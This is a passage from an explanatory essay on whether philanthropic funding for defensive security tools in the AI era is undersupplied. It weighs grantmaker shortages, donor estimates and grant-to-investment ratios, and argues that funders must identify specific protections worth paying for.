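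That last reason supports part of Scott's point, because a group waiting in a queue is short of money whatever the cause. All five of his examples work mainly on AI research, training or journalism, so the exchange also provides little evidence about protective tools. PHP's maintainers had a different shortage, which salaries could partly relieve.

The shortage of grantmakers would matter more if the expected wave of donations arrived. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that donors could spend $37–100 billion a year across a broad range of causes. Bringing the stricter ratio down to ten to one would take $4.7 billion a year for protective tools, or 5 to 13 percent of that spending. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly over $100 million. At those rates, distributing the extra money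 would take 45 to 150 new grantmakers. The *Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving has about 70 staff for all its AI safety work.

### Undersupplied at any ratio

Ten to one is an arbitrary target, and nobody has shown what the right ratio would be. Defence might need far less money than capability research, since one repair to a widely used library protects everyone who installs it. But it might need more if each new model gives attackers fresh weaknesses to exploit.

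Buterin and Nielsen's argument that markets undersupply protection doesn't depend on how defensive grants compare with investment in AI capability. The overhaul of the file-unpacking library would be worth funding whether the technology industry spent $7 billion or $700 billion on data centres, and no single company would have a reason to pay for it in either case.

Axios makes a similar observation about real operators of critical infrastructure, which it says have long lacked the budget, staff and time to improve their security. This was true before the AI boom. Muehlhauser also writes that the world has very little of the infrastructure it needs for rapid change in AI, so his complaint about grantmakers is compatible with a severe shortage of defence.

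The stronger argument for more funding is harder to make than citing a striking ratio between AI capability investment and defensive grants. A funder has to find a specific protection that is worth more than it costs, show that nobody else is about to pay for it, and have someone ready to do the work.
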